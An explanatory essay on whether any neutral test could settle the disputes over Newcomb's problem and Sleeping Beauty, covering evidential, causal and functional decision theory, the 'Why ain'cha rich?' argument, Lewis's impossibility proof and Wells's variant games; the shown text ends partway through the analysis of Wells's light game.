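# Is there a neutral test of who is right about Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty?

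## What are the two disputes, and what would a neutral test be?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about rational choice, and the Sleeping Beauty problem is one about rational belief. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of a person's decision, and the question is what she should do. In Sleeping Beauty, a person cannot tell which day it is, and the question is how confident she should be about a coin toss. Philosophers took up Newcomb's problem in 1969 and Sleeping Beauty around 2000, and they still disagree about both.

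They also disagree about what would count as getting the answer right. Two philosophers with rival theories of choice could watch a thousand people open Newcomb's boxes, agree about how much money each person got, and still disagree about who chose well. They lack a shared success criterion, meaning a measure of how well a decision theory or a rule of belief does, like the one weather forecasters have when they check their forecasts against whether it rained. Whether any criterion could serve both sides depends on exactly what they dispute.

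### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb thought up the puzzle in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party, through the mathematician David Kruskal, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) made it famous.

In Newcomb's problem, a woman faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or take both. Before she arrived, a predictor forecast her choice and put the million in the closed box only if it forecast that she would take that box alone. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the predictor a record of 99 percent correct forecasts. The woman knows all of this, and nothing she does now will change what is in the closed box.

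| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under both of the older theories of choice, she should compare expected values, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ over which probabilities to use.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that, if she learned she had done it, would lead her to expect the best outcome. Learning that she had taken one box would make her 99 percent sure that the box was full. Learning that she had taken both would make her 99 percent sure that it was empty. If she values money in proportion to its amount, the sums are:

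- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box, and by a wide margin.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act whose expected effects are best. Her act has no effect on the contents of the closed box, so a causal theorist holds the chance of a full box at the same number, *p*, whichever act is under consideration:

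- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff exactly $1,000 higher, whatever *p* is. If she thinks the opaque box is as likely full as empty, she expects $501,000 from taking both and $500,000 from taking only that box. The difference is still $1,000 if she is nearly certain the box is empty because she knows she is the sort of person who takes both.

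The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the causal calculation by imagining a friend who has seen inside the closed box and wants the woman to end up with as much money as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the closed one is full or empty, so the woman can follow the advice without hearing it. The reasoning behind the evidential calculation is that people who leave the thousand nearly always go home with a million, while people who take it nearly always go home with a thousand, and she can choose which group to be in. This reasoning leads to the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, the complaint that two-boxers foreseeably end up poorer.

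The theories conflict even if the predictor is only very slightly better than a coin toss, far short of 99 percent reliable. Let *q* be the probability of a correct forecast. On EDT, taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000 − *q* × $1,000,000, so taking one is better when *q* exceeds 0.5005. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the general formula: the theories conflict when reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If the predictor is more accurate for one kind of chooser than the other, the relevant figure is the average of the two rates.

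Because the threshold is so low, Newcomb's problem can arise between ordinary people, without a science-fiction predictor. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people choose separately, and each does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither betrayed than if both did. Lewis rewrote the payoffs so that each prisoner may take a thousand dollars and gets a million only if the partner leaves a thousand behind. The partner's choice replaces the forecast. If the two think even a little alike, each one's choice is some evidence about the other's, and a slight likeness may be enough to pass 0.5005. Lewis, a causal theorist, thought one should take the thousand however alike the partners are. He argued that anyone with a view about one of these cases has a view about the other.

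Philosophers are split on Newcomb's problem, though specialists are less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 31 percent of about 1,070 philosophers who responded favoured taking one box and 39 percent favoured taking two. Among the 48 decision theorists in that group, 21 percent favoured one box and 73 percent favoured two.

### Functions and policies

In a newer family of views, the chooser sees herself as choosing something other than a single act. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, she should choose the output of her decision procedure that would be best given everything that depends on that procedure, including predictions of it. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other to do so. A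 good predictor in effect runs the same decision procedure as the chooser. She must therefore suppose that if her procedure returned "take both", the predictor's model did too and the box is probably empty, so she takes one box.

EDT gives the same verdict, but the theories disagree on other cases. Suppose that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself does no harm. On the usual reading of EDT, an agent should abstain, since learning that she smoked would be evidence that she has the lesion. Some evidential theorists dispute this reading. On CDT she may as well smoke. FDT agrees with CDT here, because the lesion contains no model of her decision procedure and so does not depend on that procedure's output. The dispute therefore has at least three sides, and two of them can agree on one case and disagree on another.

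Policy-based views are closely related. They say that one should choose the policy, or rule for what to do in every situation one might face, that looks best from some earlier standpoint, and then follow it even when a different act looks better at the time. Causal theorists can accept part of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the view that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor makes the forecast, but irrational to take one box when the moment comes. So theorists can also disagree about whether to evaluate acts, dispositions or policies.

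### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday, researchers explain an experiment to Beauty, put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell which day it is when she wakes. How strongly should she then believe that the coin landed heads?

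Halfers answer 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that the coin was fair, so her degree of belief in heads was 1/2. She also knew that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing new when she wakes and has no reason to change her mind.

Thirders answer 1/3. If the experiment were run many times, about a third of all the wakings would follow heads, since heads produces one waking and tails produces two. Beauty cannot tell her present waking from any of the others, so thirders argue that her credence in heads should equal that fraction.

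Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, set out both answers and then argued for 1/3 without relying on repeated runs. When Beauty wakes, she might be in one of three situations: Monday with heads, Monday with tails, or Tuesday with tails. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so the two tails situations are equally likely. The researchers could toss the coin on Monday night, since the result makes no difference until then. So if she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, as she would for any fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet. Monday with heads and Monday with tails are therefore equally likely too, which means each of the three situations has a probability of 1/3.

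A halfer must reject some step of this argument. Suppose Beauty gives heads 1/2 and divides the other half evenly between the two tails situations. When she learns that it is Monday, she rules out tails and Tuesday, which had probability 1/4. The ordinary rule for updating beliefs then raises her confidence in heads to 2/3, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet. Some halfers accept this. Others keep her confidence at 1/2 and deny that the ordinary rule applies to evidence about what day it is.

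The thirder position has a drawback too. On Sunday Beauty believes heads to degree 1/2, but she is certain that on Monday she will believe it to degree 1/3. In between, she learns nothing that rules out a way the world might be, and she loses no memories, since the drug comes later. This violates the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that someone who foresees coming to a belief in this way should hold it already. Elga concluded that the principle has an exception. A halfer can instead keep the principle and reject 1/3.

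Ackermans (2024), a committed thirder, judges in *Sleeping Beauty* that most of the field now sides with the thirders, but sees no consensus coming on either the answer or where the disagreement comes from. Bets on the coin don't obviously help either, because a bet that pays at every waking favours different odds from a bet that pays once per toss.

### Begging the question

An argument begs the question when it relies on a premise that only those who already accept its conclusion have reason to grant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the standard example of arguing that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but supporters and opponents of the death penalty disagree about whether an execution is murder, and the argument simply assumes that it is. Fallacy Files' *Begging the Question* gives a broader definition,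 under which an argument begs the question if it assumes a controversial point that the other side has not conceded.

A test can beg the question as easily as an argument can. Suppose two friends disagree about whether it is better to play chess by attacking early or by waiting for the opponent's mistakes. One proposes to settle it by looking through some games to see which style is bolder. The attacking style will win, but the other friend will have no reason to change her mind, because she never thought boldness made a style good. The proposal need not contain any false statement or mistake in logic to have this flaw. If they had agreed to count victories against the same opponents, both would have had reason to accept the result. The attacking style might still be the better one, so showing that a test begs the question doesn't show that the theory it favours is mistaken.

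Each side of Newcomb's problem can accuse the other of begging the question. Causal theorists often explain the wealth of one-boxers by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this explanation, offered on its own, begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is irrational. A causal theorist can object similarly to ranking acts by the average winnings of the people who perform them, because for someone facing the boxes, that average is the act's evidential expected value.

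### Three conditions on a neutral test

The equivalent of counting victories would have to be, at a minimum, a test that each side could accept before seeing the result. Since anyone can usually work out quickly which theory a given test favours, this requirement has to concern each side's reasons. A side can accept a test in advance if its own view, setting aside the predicted result, gives it grounds to think that passing the test is a sign of being right. A causal theorist who rejects a test merely because she loses by it has not shown that it is biased, but she has a fair complaint if she rejects it because it measures something she never considered the purpose of choice. Since there are more than two parties, a test can be acceptable to two of them and not to a third.

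A test must also favor one answer in the disputed cases. Many standards meet the first condition but not this one. Halfers and thirders agree that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, but assigning 1/2 to heads and 1/2 to tails obeys them, and so does assigning 1/3 and 2/3. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend the same act in ordinary decisions, where an act is evidence only for what it causes, so no number of such decisions can show which theory is right. People's judgments already diverge in the cases where the theories' recommendations differ.

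Finally, the verdict should not change with a choice of description on which the sides already differ. Some redescriptions are harmless, and nobody thinks it matters whether the boxes hold dollars or pounds. Others carry the whole dispute. The table above sorts the possibilities by whether the closed box is full, and taking both boxes is better in each column. One could just as truthfully sort them by whether the predictor was right:

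| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the second table, neither row is better in every column. If the woman gives the first column 99 percent whatever she does, her expected payoffs are the evidential figures, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Even a rule that sounds like common ground, such as "never take an option that is worse in every column", rules out one-boxing in the first table and nothing in the second.

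*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that causal theorists want the columns of a decision table to be states that the act does not influence, while evidential theorists want states whose probability stays the same whichever act the agent learns she has done. "The box is full" meets the causal demand but not the evidential one. "The predictor was right" meets the evidential demand but not the causal one, because once the box has its contents, her choice settles whether the prediction was correct. Each camp accuses the other of the mistake made by a student who reasons that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that studying spoils her evening either way, and that she should therefore not study.

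Sleeping Beauty has the same feature in a simpler form. Over many runs of the experiment, the coin lands heads in about half of the tosses, but only about a third of the wakings follow heads. Anyone who tests Beauty's belief against the frequency of heads must first choose whether to count tosses or wakings, and halfers and thirders would have little left to argue about if they agreed on that choice.

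## Do the one-boxers' riches show that two-boxing is a mistake?

The simplest way to test the two sides of Newcomb's problem is to count their money. When the predictor is 99 percent accurate, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. One-boxers have taunted two-boxers with the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument since the 1970s. Both sides accept the averages but disagree about whether they bear on what the woman in front of the boxes should do.

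### The argument step by step

The philosophers Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, call this challenge the best-known argument for EDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
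4. Therefore CDT commits anyone who faces Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option.
5. If everyone knows that the act CDT counts as irrational will do better on average, then that act is the rational one.

The word "foreseeably" matters. A woman who spends her rent on a lottery ticket and wins will be richer than her careful neighbour, but nobody could have expected her to win, so her winnings don't show that buying the ticket was wise. Two-boxers can't call their smaller winnings unforeseeable, because they knew before choosing that they would probably leave with a thousand dollars.

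Averages also even out ordinary luck. The predictor occasionally errs, and a two-boxer leaves with $1,001,000. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer named Erica answers a two-boxer named Chloe on this point by imagining that they play repeatedly. The more often they play, the closer it comes to certain that each player's average winnings will match what she should have expected.

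Nobody has to run the game to check the first premise. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that anyone who accepts the description of the problem already has reason to accept that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists accept this premise but object to the steps that follow.

### Gibbard and Harper's reply

Allan Gibbard and William Harper were among the first to formulate causal decision theory (CDT). In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981), they hold that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she did it. In Newcomb's problem, this leads to two-boxing. They answer the objection that one-boxers end up richer by saying that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

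In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on a book by Ahmed, Schwarz explains the reply by comparing what each person got with what they could have had. A one-boxer who left with a million chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum. A two-boxer who left with a thousand chose between $1,000 and nothing and took the larger. Schwarz compares the riches argument to advising people to fly first class because everyone in first class is rich. The advice is bad because the passengers had their money before they bought their tickets.

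Yudkowsky and Soares complained that calling one-boxers irrational assumes the point at issue. Their complaint would not apply if two-boxers could answer the argument from riches without that assumption. Perhaps every theory of rational choice, including EDT, has to allow that a clever enough predictor could enrich people who violate it. If so, the one-boxers' riches would not show that two-boxing is a mistake, whichever theory one accepts.

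### Lewis's predictor changes sides

Lewis asked this question in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). A two-boxer himself, he agreed with Gibbard and Harper that the predictor rewards irrationality, though he preferred to say "pre-rewards" because one-boxing doesn't cause the million to be there. He then asked whether this moral was common ground or just more two-boxer doctrine, which one-boxers could consistently deny.

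To find out, he imagined that the predictor changes its rule. Until now it has left the million when it predicted one-boxing, which is irrational on CDT. It now announces that it will leave the million only when it predicts the choice that is irrational on EDT, whichever that is. If neither choice is irrational on EDT, it will never leave the million. The predictor is as accurate as before, and the woman is almost certain that it has predicted her choice correctly.

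Which choice is irrational on EDT depends on two of her probabilities. Let *a* be the probability she gives to the million being in the box if she takes one box, and *b* the probability she gives to it if she takes both. Then the two choices are worth:

- One box: *a* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *b* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is better when *a* is greater than *b* + 0.001, where 0.001 is the sure thousand divided by the million. There are only three possibilities, and Lewis showed that each is self-contradictory.

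Suppose *a* is less than *b* + 0.001. Then taking one box is irrational according to EDT, so the predictor leaves the million if it forecasts one-boxing. The woman knows this and trusts the forecast, so *a* is close to 1 and *b* is close to 0. But then *a* is far greater than *b* + 0.001, which contradicts the assumption.

Suppose instead that *a* is greater than *b* + 0.001. Then taking both boxes is irrational, so the predictor puts the million in the box if it forecasts two-boxing. That makes *a* close to 0 and *b* close to 1, which contradicts the assumption that *a* is greater.

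Finally, suppose that *a* equals *b* + 0.001. The choices tie, so neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million. Then *a* and *b* are both close to 0, and *a* can't exceed *b* by 0.001. This contradiction is the most delicate of the three, because it requires the woman's doubt about the announcement to be less than one chance in a thousand. Allowing her more doubt wouldn't help the two-boxers, though, since in a tie there is no irrational choice for the predictor to reward.

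So the new problem is impossible. Once the predictor convincingly announces a reward for a choice, making that choice becomes excellent evidence of being rich, which makes it rational on EDT. The same choice would have to be both rational and irrational.

The original predictor doesn't have this problem. It promises a million dollars to people it expects to take one box, which makes the woman's choice evidence of whether the million is there. But her choice doesn't affect whether it is there, so taking both boxes would still get her $1,000 more than taking one, and one-boxing remains irrational on CDT.

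Lewis reported with regret that the two sides did not share Gibbard and Harper's moral, and concluded that "it's a standoff." Two-boxers can consistently keep denying that the riches prove anything, and one-boxers can consistently keep disagreeing. He allowed one exception: people who defy EDT might get rich by surprise if the predictor kept its policy secret. This doesn't help two-boxers, who can't claim that their own poverty surprised them.

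### An agent who already knows what she will do

Lewis considered an objection that had come up in discussion. Suppose the woman is sure that she will do whatever is rational on EDT. She concludes that the predictor has almost certainly not left her the million, so it is rational to take both boxes and get her thousand. If this is right, EDT recommends two-boxing in the new problem, the million goes to people who irrationally take one box, and the evidential theorist can foresee this. Both sides would then accept the moral after all.

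The first of the three cases was supposed to rule this out, because it puts *a* close to 1. But *a* is a conditional probability, and calculating it means dividing by the probability that she takes one box. If she is certain that she won't, that probability is 0, so *a* is undefined and no contradiction follows.

Lewis replied that the objection treats her as both deliberating and certain of the result. If she is certain what she will do, she has no decision left to make, and on EDT there is no longer any difference between a rational and an irrational choice. If she is still deliberating, she must be unsure of her probabilities, her preferences or the standard of rationality she will end up following. Lewis thought that here she was most plausibly unsure of the standard. In that case she can't start from the premise that she will choose rationally.

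Someone might doubt that deliberation requires this much uncertainty, since people sometimes think through a choice whose outcome they could easily foresee. But they would still need a value for *a*, because EDT recommends nothing without one. If one-boxing is irrational, the predictor has promised the million to the people it expects to choose irrationally, so the natural value is close to 1, which brings the contradiction back.

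### What the asymmetry is worth

Lewis's proof shows a real difference between the theories. Someone who follows CDT can know, as she chooses, that people who make the other choice generally end up richer, but someone who follows EDT can't know this if "generally" refers to people with the same evidence as hers.

EDT defines value so that if an agent's evidence indicates that the people who make some choice end up richer, that choice has the higher value. The one-boxers' greater wealth is therefore not independent support for EDT.

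CDT provides a matching guarantee that someone who follows it never has to admit, by the probabilities she is using, that the other act would have left her better off. A one-boxer has to admit that two-boxing would certainly have done so. In Gallow's dialogue, Erica agrees that she would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, but still thinks she chose correctly. Each theory is therefore open to only one of the two complaints, and the proof doesn't establish which complaint is the serious one.

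Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, objects that CDT separates what a person ought to do from what she ought to hope for. It does, since a two-boxer would be delighted to learn that she was about to take one box, because this would mean that the opaque box was probably full, and she still thinks she should take both. A causal theorist can answer that the two also differ in ordinary life. Feeling no need to see a doctor is good news, but it would be foolish to stay away from the doctor just to get that news. An evidential theorist can reply that a person who knows how she feels learns nothing more from staying away, so EDT doesn't recommend it either. Horwich's objection is therefore persuasive mainly to people who already doubt that causes are what matter.

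### Which premise each side rejects

Wells restates the riches argument with the explicit premise that a choice is rational exactly when it has the highest expected return. A choice's expected return is its value according to EDT, so this premise states EDT, the theory the argument is supposed to support.

This is less obvious in Ahmed and Price's version. "One-boxing foreseeably does better" could mean that people who one-box will foreseeably have more money. That follows from the averages, and a causal theorist can accept it. She can also accept that CDT commits her to the choice whose takers will have less. She rejects only the last step, that one-boxing is therefore rational. But the phrase could also mean that the woman would have more money if she took one box. A causal theorist would care a great deal about that, but it doesn't follow from the averages, and she thinks it is false.

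Chloe's objection in Gallow's dialogue makes the difference easy to see in numbers. She thinks it unfair to compare her winnings with Erica's, because Erica had more money in front of her. She would rather ask how each choice would have done if the closed box had been full equally often. With the 99 percent predictor, the average winnings are:

| | Box full as often as one-boxers find it (99%) | Box full as often as two-boxers find it (1%) |
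|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Take both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

Both sides accept all four figures. Erica compares the top left with the bottom right, because these are the sums that one-boxers and two-boxers actually take home. Chloe compares the figures within a column, where two-boxing always wins by $1,000. Even before knowing which choice either comparison favoured, a causal theorist would have had no reason to trust Erica's, because it mixes the effect of a choice with the effect of how the box was filled. Likewise, an evidential theorist would have had no reason to trust Chloe's, because it includes cases that almost never happen, such as large numbers of two-boxers in front of full boxes.

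Wells also considers a version of the argument that doesn't define rationality in terms of returns. It claims that the best explanation of the one-boxers' wealth is that EDT gives good advice. Wells objects with a game called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts the million in the closed box if it judges that the player has blue eyes. If blue-eyed players tend to take one box and other players tend to take both, the one-boxers will be far richer. But they will be richer because of their eyes, and each of them gave up $1,000 and gained nothing by it. Wells thinks that Newcomb's problem works the same way, with some feature of the brain in place of eye colour.

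Evidential theorists can answer this with material Wells himself supplies. Players in Bluecomb know the colour of their own eyes, so their choice gives them no evidence about it, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the woman doesn't know whether she has the brain feature, and her choice is strong evidence about it. The two games are alike if only the effects of a choice matter, but not if what it indicates matters too. Bluecomb does show that wealth alone is poor evidence of good choosing. Before comparing rich and poor people, we have to decide which differences between them to set aside.

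The two sides could both accept a rule that people's winnings reflect on their choices only if their circumstances are alike in everything except the choice and whatever the choice makes a difference to. This rule gives the right result in Bluecomb, where choosing makes no difference to eye colour. To apply it to Newcomb's problem, however, they must decide whether taking one box makes a difference to what the closed box contains. If making a difference means causing, taking one box makes no difference to the contents, and comparing rich one-boxers with poor two-boxers is unfair, but if it means being evidence for, taking one box does make a difference, and the comparison is fair. So the riches argument needs a premise that only someone who had already rejected CDT would grant. A causal theorist would beg the question in the same way if she argued that rational people do what makes a difference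 and assumed that only causes make a difference.

### Ahmed's case for counting the money

Ahmed thinks the riches argument is strong, even after considering the reply that one-boxers had better options. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), as Schwarz quotes him, he grants that taking both boxes is best given the woman's situation, but says this "looks beside the point". He thinks causal theorists have only an intuition that it matters how things would have gone otherwise, and that they keep it despite "overwhelming empirical evidence" that people who pay attention to such things do worse.

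The evidence that one-boxers end up richer comes from imagined repetitions of the game. Causal theorists can instead imagine repetitions in which the contents of the closed box stay the same, and in those two-boxers come out ahead. Ahmed objects that no one has a reason to care about those repetitions in particular that doesn't beg the question. Schwarz, a causal theorist, agrees that he has no such reason, but adds that Ahmed has none for grouping together people who have the same information when they choose.

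Ahmed needs some way of sorting them, because comparing winnings alone would also count against EDT. If both boxes are transparent, the woman's choice gives her no further evidence about their contents, so both CDT and EDT recommend taking both. The rare person who sees a million and still leaves the thousand will usually be richer than the evidential theorist, who usually sees an empty box. In Gallow's dialogue, a player called Fred does this, and Erica thinks he was wrong to leave the thousand. When Chloe points out that Fred is richer, Erica says that the comparison is unfair because she and Fred had different evidence.

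Erica can reasonably say this, but it means that she too rejects the unrestricted principle that whoever foreseeably ends up richer chose better. Weatherson argues that evidential theorists can't use the principle consistently, since they foreseeably end up poorer than some causal theorists in certain games. Ahmed restricts the principle by counting an outcome as foreseeable only if the agent could foresee it from her evidence at the time of choice. Schwarz replies that scoring a rule by its expected payoff on that evidence, conditional on each act, is the same as checking whether it conforms to EDT. Supporters of FDT avoid Erica's difficulty by treating the full and empty transparent boxes as relevantly the same situation, and by their count Fred did well.

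In a later essay, Ahmed accepts that a fair comparison must give people equal opportunities, but disputes what counts as one. According to *Newcomb's Problem*, Spencer's review of the 2018 collection that includes the essay, Ahmed distinguishes two kinds. You have a causal opportunity to get a prize if you get it through what you do, or if you would have had a real chance of getting it by acting differently. Something is an evidential opportunity for you if your confidence that it is true depends on what you currently intend to do. One-boxers and two-boxers usually have different causal opportunities, but their evidential opportunities are the same as long as the predictor is reliable but fallible. Ahmed argues that a fair comparison holds evidential opportunities equal, in which case one-boxers again end up richer.

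Spencer isn't persuaded, because deception alone can improve people's evidential opportunities. If poor people can't become rich, convincing them that hard work will make them rich gives them only an evidential opportunity. Ahmed could answer that the woman's confidence isn't a delusion, since the predictor's record supports it. That would answer the example, but Spencer also thinks a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 is clearly a better opportunity than a choice between $1,000 and nothing. By Ahmed's definition, it isn't better when the people choosing have the same evidence.

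Ahmed has also tried to show that some two-boxers can't use the opportunity reply without contradicting themselves. *Frankfurt Cases and the Newcomb Problem* (Ahmed 2019) compares Newcomb's problem with a kind of example from debates about free will. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts of her own accord, but a hidden intervener would have made her act that way if she had been about to do otherwise. Advocates of these cases typically claim that the intervener deprives her of the opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this claim can't also say that two-boxers who got a thousand never had an opportunity to get more. If he is right, causal theorists who hold both views must give up one of them, but his argument doesn't affect those who reject the claim about Frankfurt cases.

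*Two-boxing is irrational* objects instead to the two-boxer's purpose. On its account, once she thinks she will take both boxes, the only aim she can give for doing so is to get more than she would have got by taking one, and this is not enough to justify the choice. But such aims are common. Someone who pays a parking fine early to get the discount wants to lose less than she otherwise would, and her purpose is easy to understand.

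### Horgan's stalemate

Terence Horgan, who set out to defend one-boxing, concluded from the matching arguments he built for both sides that the dispute was a stalemate. *against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho 2025) reproduces these arguments from Horgan's collected essays on paradoxes. Both concern a perfect predictor and start from the idea that a person should consider only the outcomes she has the power to bring about.

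Two-boxers argue that the closed box is already full or empty when the player chooses, and that in either case she does best by taking both boxes.

In the argument for one-boxing, the chooser knows that the forecast is correct even though she doesn't know which choice she will make. So she has no power to prove the predictor wrong. She can take both boxes and get $1,000, or take one and get $1,000,000, but she cannot leave with $1,001,000 or with nothing. The best outcome she can bring about therefore comes from taking one box.

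The second argument depends on what Horgan calls act-independent knowledge, meaning knowledge that doesn't rest on any evidence about which act the chooser will perform. The blogger says she can't have such knowledge here, because she could know that her act will match the forecast only by working it out from the forecast and the act. This seems too strict. A traveller who knows that the same signal sets two station clocks can know that they agree without looking at either.

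The blogger allows for connections of this kind but thinks they lead to a dilemma. If the connection settles the chooser's act regardless of her deliberation, she has nothing to decide. If her deliberation could still lead her to act against the prediction, she can no longer be sure that the two will match. But the predictor may have built its record on people who deliberated about these same boxes. Their deliberation could also have broken the match but rarely did, so the record could give her good reason to expect a match before she has any idea what she will choose.

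Even with this kind of knowledge, Horgan found he could show only that a person may rationally ignore the outcomes in which the predictor is wrong, not that she must. He concluded that Newcomb's problem is a "deep antinomy of practical reason". In his view, being rational involves both maximising expected value and never choosing a dominated option, one that is worse than another however things stand, and these two principles conflict in Newcomb's problem.

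## Is there a comparison that both sides would call fair?

In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe complains that the one-boxer had more money in front of her. If that is what undermines the riches argument, there are two ways to repair it. One is to find a decision problem where nobody can make that complaint and see who ends up richer. The other is to keep Newcomb's problem but measure something other than final winnings.

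Wells begins the search for a fair problem with an ordinary one. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 cheque in a box if it lands heads, or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. A player may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Players who take it for free gain $1,000 a round on average, and players who buy it lose $2,000. Everyone would agree that the buyers end up poorer because they choose badly, since they get the cheque as often as anyone else.

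According to Wells, this comparison is fair because the players face the same mixture of circumstances. He defines a person's circumstance as how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She has no control over it, so it should not count for or against her choice. An evidential theorist may object to the word "causally", but she need not do so here, because buying the box neither affects what it contains nor is evidence about it. The difficulty is giving the players the same mixture of circumstances in a problem where the two theories recommend different choices.

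### When both boxes are transparent

Causal theorists often answer the riches argument with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player can see whether the million is there before she chooses. Gibbard and Harper described an early form, quoted in Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), in which the player opens the closed box and then decides whether to take the thousand as well. In the usual form today, both boxes are transparent. In the version described in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the player would take only that box on seeing it full.

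Under both EDT and CDT, a player who can see the contents should take everything. The predictor foresees this, so followers of both theories nearly always find the second box empty. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, they average $11,000. Someone who would leave the $1,000 if the second box were full, but take it if that box were empty, averages just over $990,000.

This gives two-boxers the "you too" reply that Chloe made with the example of Fred. An evidential theorist who taunts them for being poor ends up equally poor here, and she thinks the rich person chose badly. Greene notes that Frank Arntzenius, a philosopher who works on decision theory, calls people who take one transparent box "insane". The evidential theorist therefore already accepts that foolish people can predictably get rich while sensible people stay poor, and the two-boxer asks her to extend the same excuse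 to Newcomb's problem.

Erica avoided the problem by comparing only people with the same evidence. She seems to have an independent reason for doing so, since she would define a decision by the chooser's evidence even if she had never heard of transparent boxes. The restriction also fits Lewis's standoff, which concerned what an evidential theorist can expect at the moment of choice, whereas the rich people in the transparent problem had different evidence when they chose.

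The principle does have a strange consequence. In a game that Wells calls Viewcomb, the player may look into the closed box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. An evidential theorist knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and that people who take both usually find nothing in the closed one. If she doesn't look, she will take only the closed box. With a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, she expects to win $101,000 if she looks and $900,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $799,000 to choose without looking.

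Wells does not fault EDT for this on grounds of wealth, because even after paying a fairly large fee, the evidential theorist ends up richer than the causal theorist, who looks and averages $101,000. A third player, who looks and then leaves the thousand no matter what, does better than both. The predictor fills the box more often for some players than for others, so the original complaint about unequal opportunities applies to Viewcomb too.

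The transparent problem can't decide between CDT and EDT, because they recommend the same choice once the boxes are visible. It does distinguish them from FDT, whose followers leave the thousand and get rich. But neither causal nor evidential theorists had any reason beforehand to compare the winnings of someone who sees a million with those of someone who sees an empty box.

### Wells's game with a light

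Wells then adds a predictor to his coin toss without letting it touch the money. The coin again decides whether the box holds the $6,000 cheque or the $4,000 invoice, and the player may again take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. After the contents are in place, a predictor forecasts whether she will buy and sets a light by the following rule:

| | Forecast: she takes it for free | Forecast: she buys it |
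|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | Light on | A second coin decides |
| Box holds the invoice | A second coin decides | Light off |

She may look at the light for free before choosing. If she would rather choose without seeing it, she must pay $2,000.

On EDT, she should pay $3,000 for a box she could take for free once she has seen whether the light is on or off, absurd as that seems. The arithmetic is simplest with a perfect predictor. If the light is on and she buys the box, the predictor forecast that she would, and under that forecast the light is on only when the box holds the cheque, so she is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes it for free instead, the cheque is there with probability 2/3, and her average gain is about $2,667. If the light is off and she takes the box for free, it certainly holds the invoice, and she loses $4,000. If she buys it instead, the cheque is there with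 probability 1/3, and her average loss is about $3,667. Buying looks better by about $333 in both cases.

Before she sees the light, however, her choice tells her nothing about the contents, and taking the box for free is better by the full $3,000:

| | Average if the light is on | Average if the light is off | Average before seeing the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
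| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

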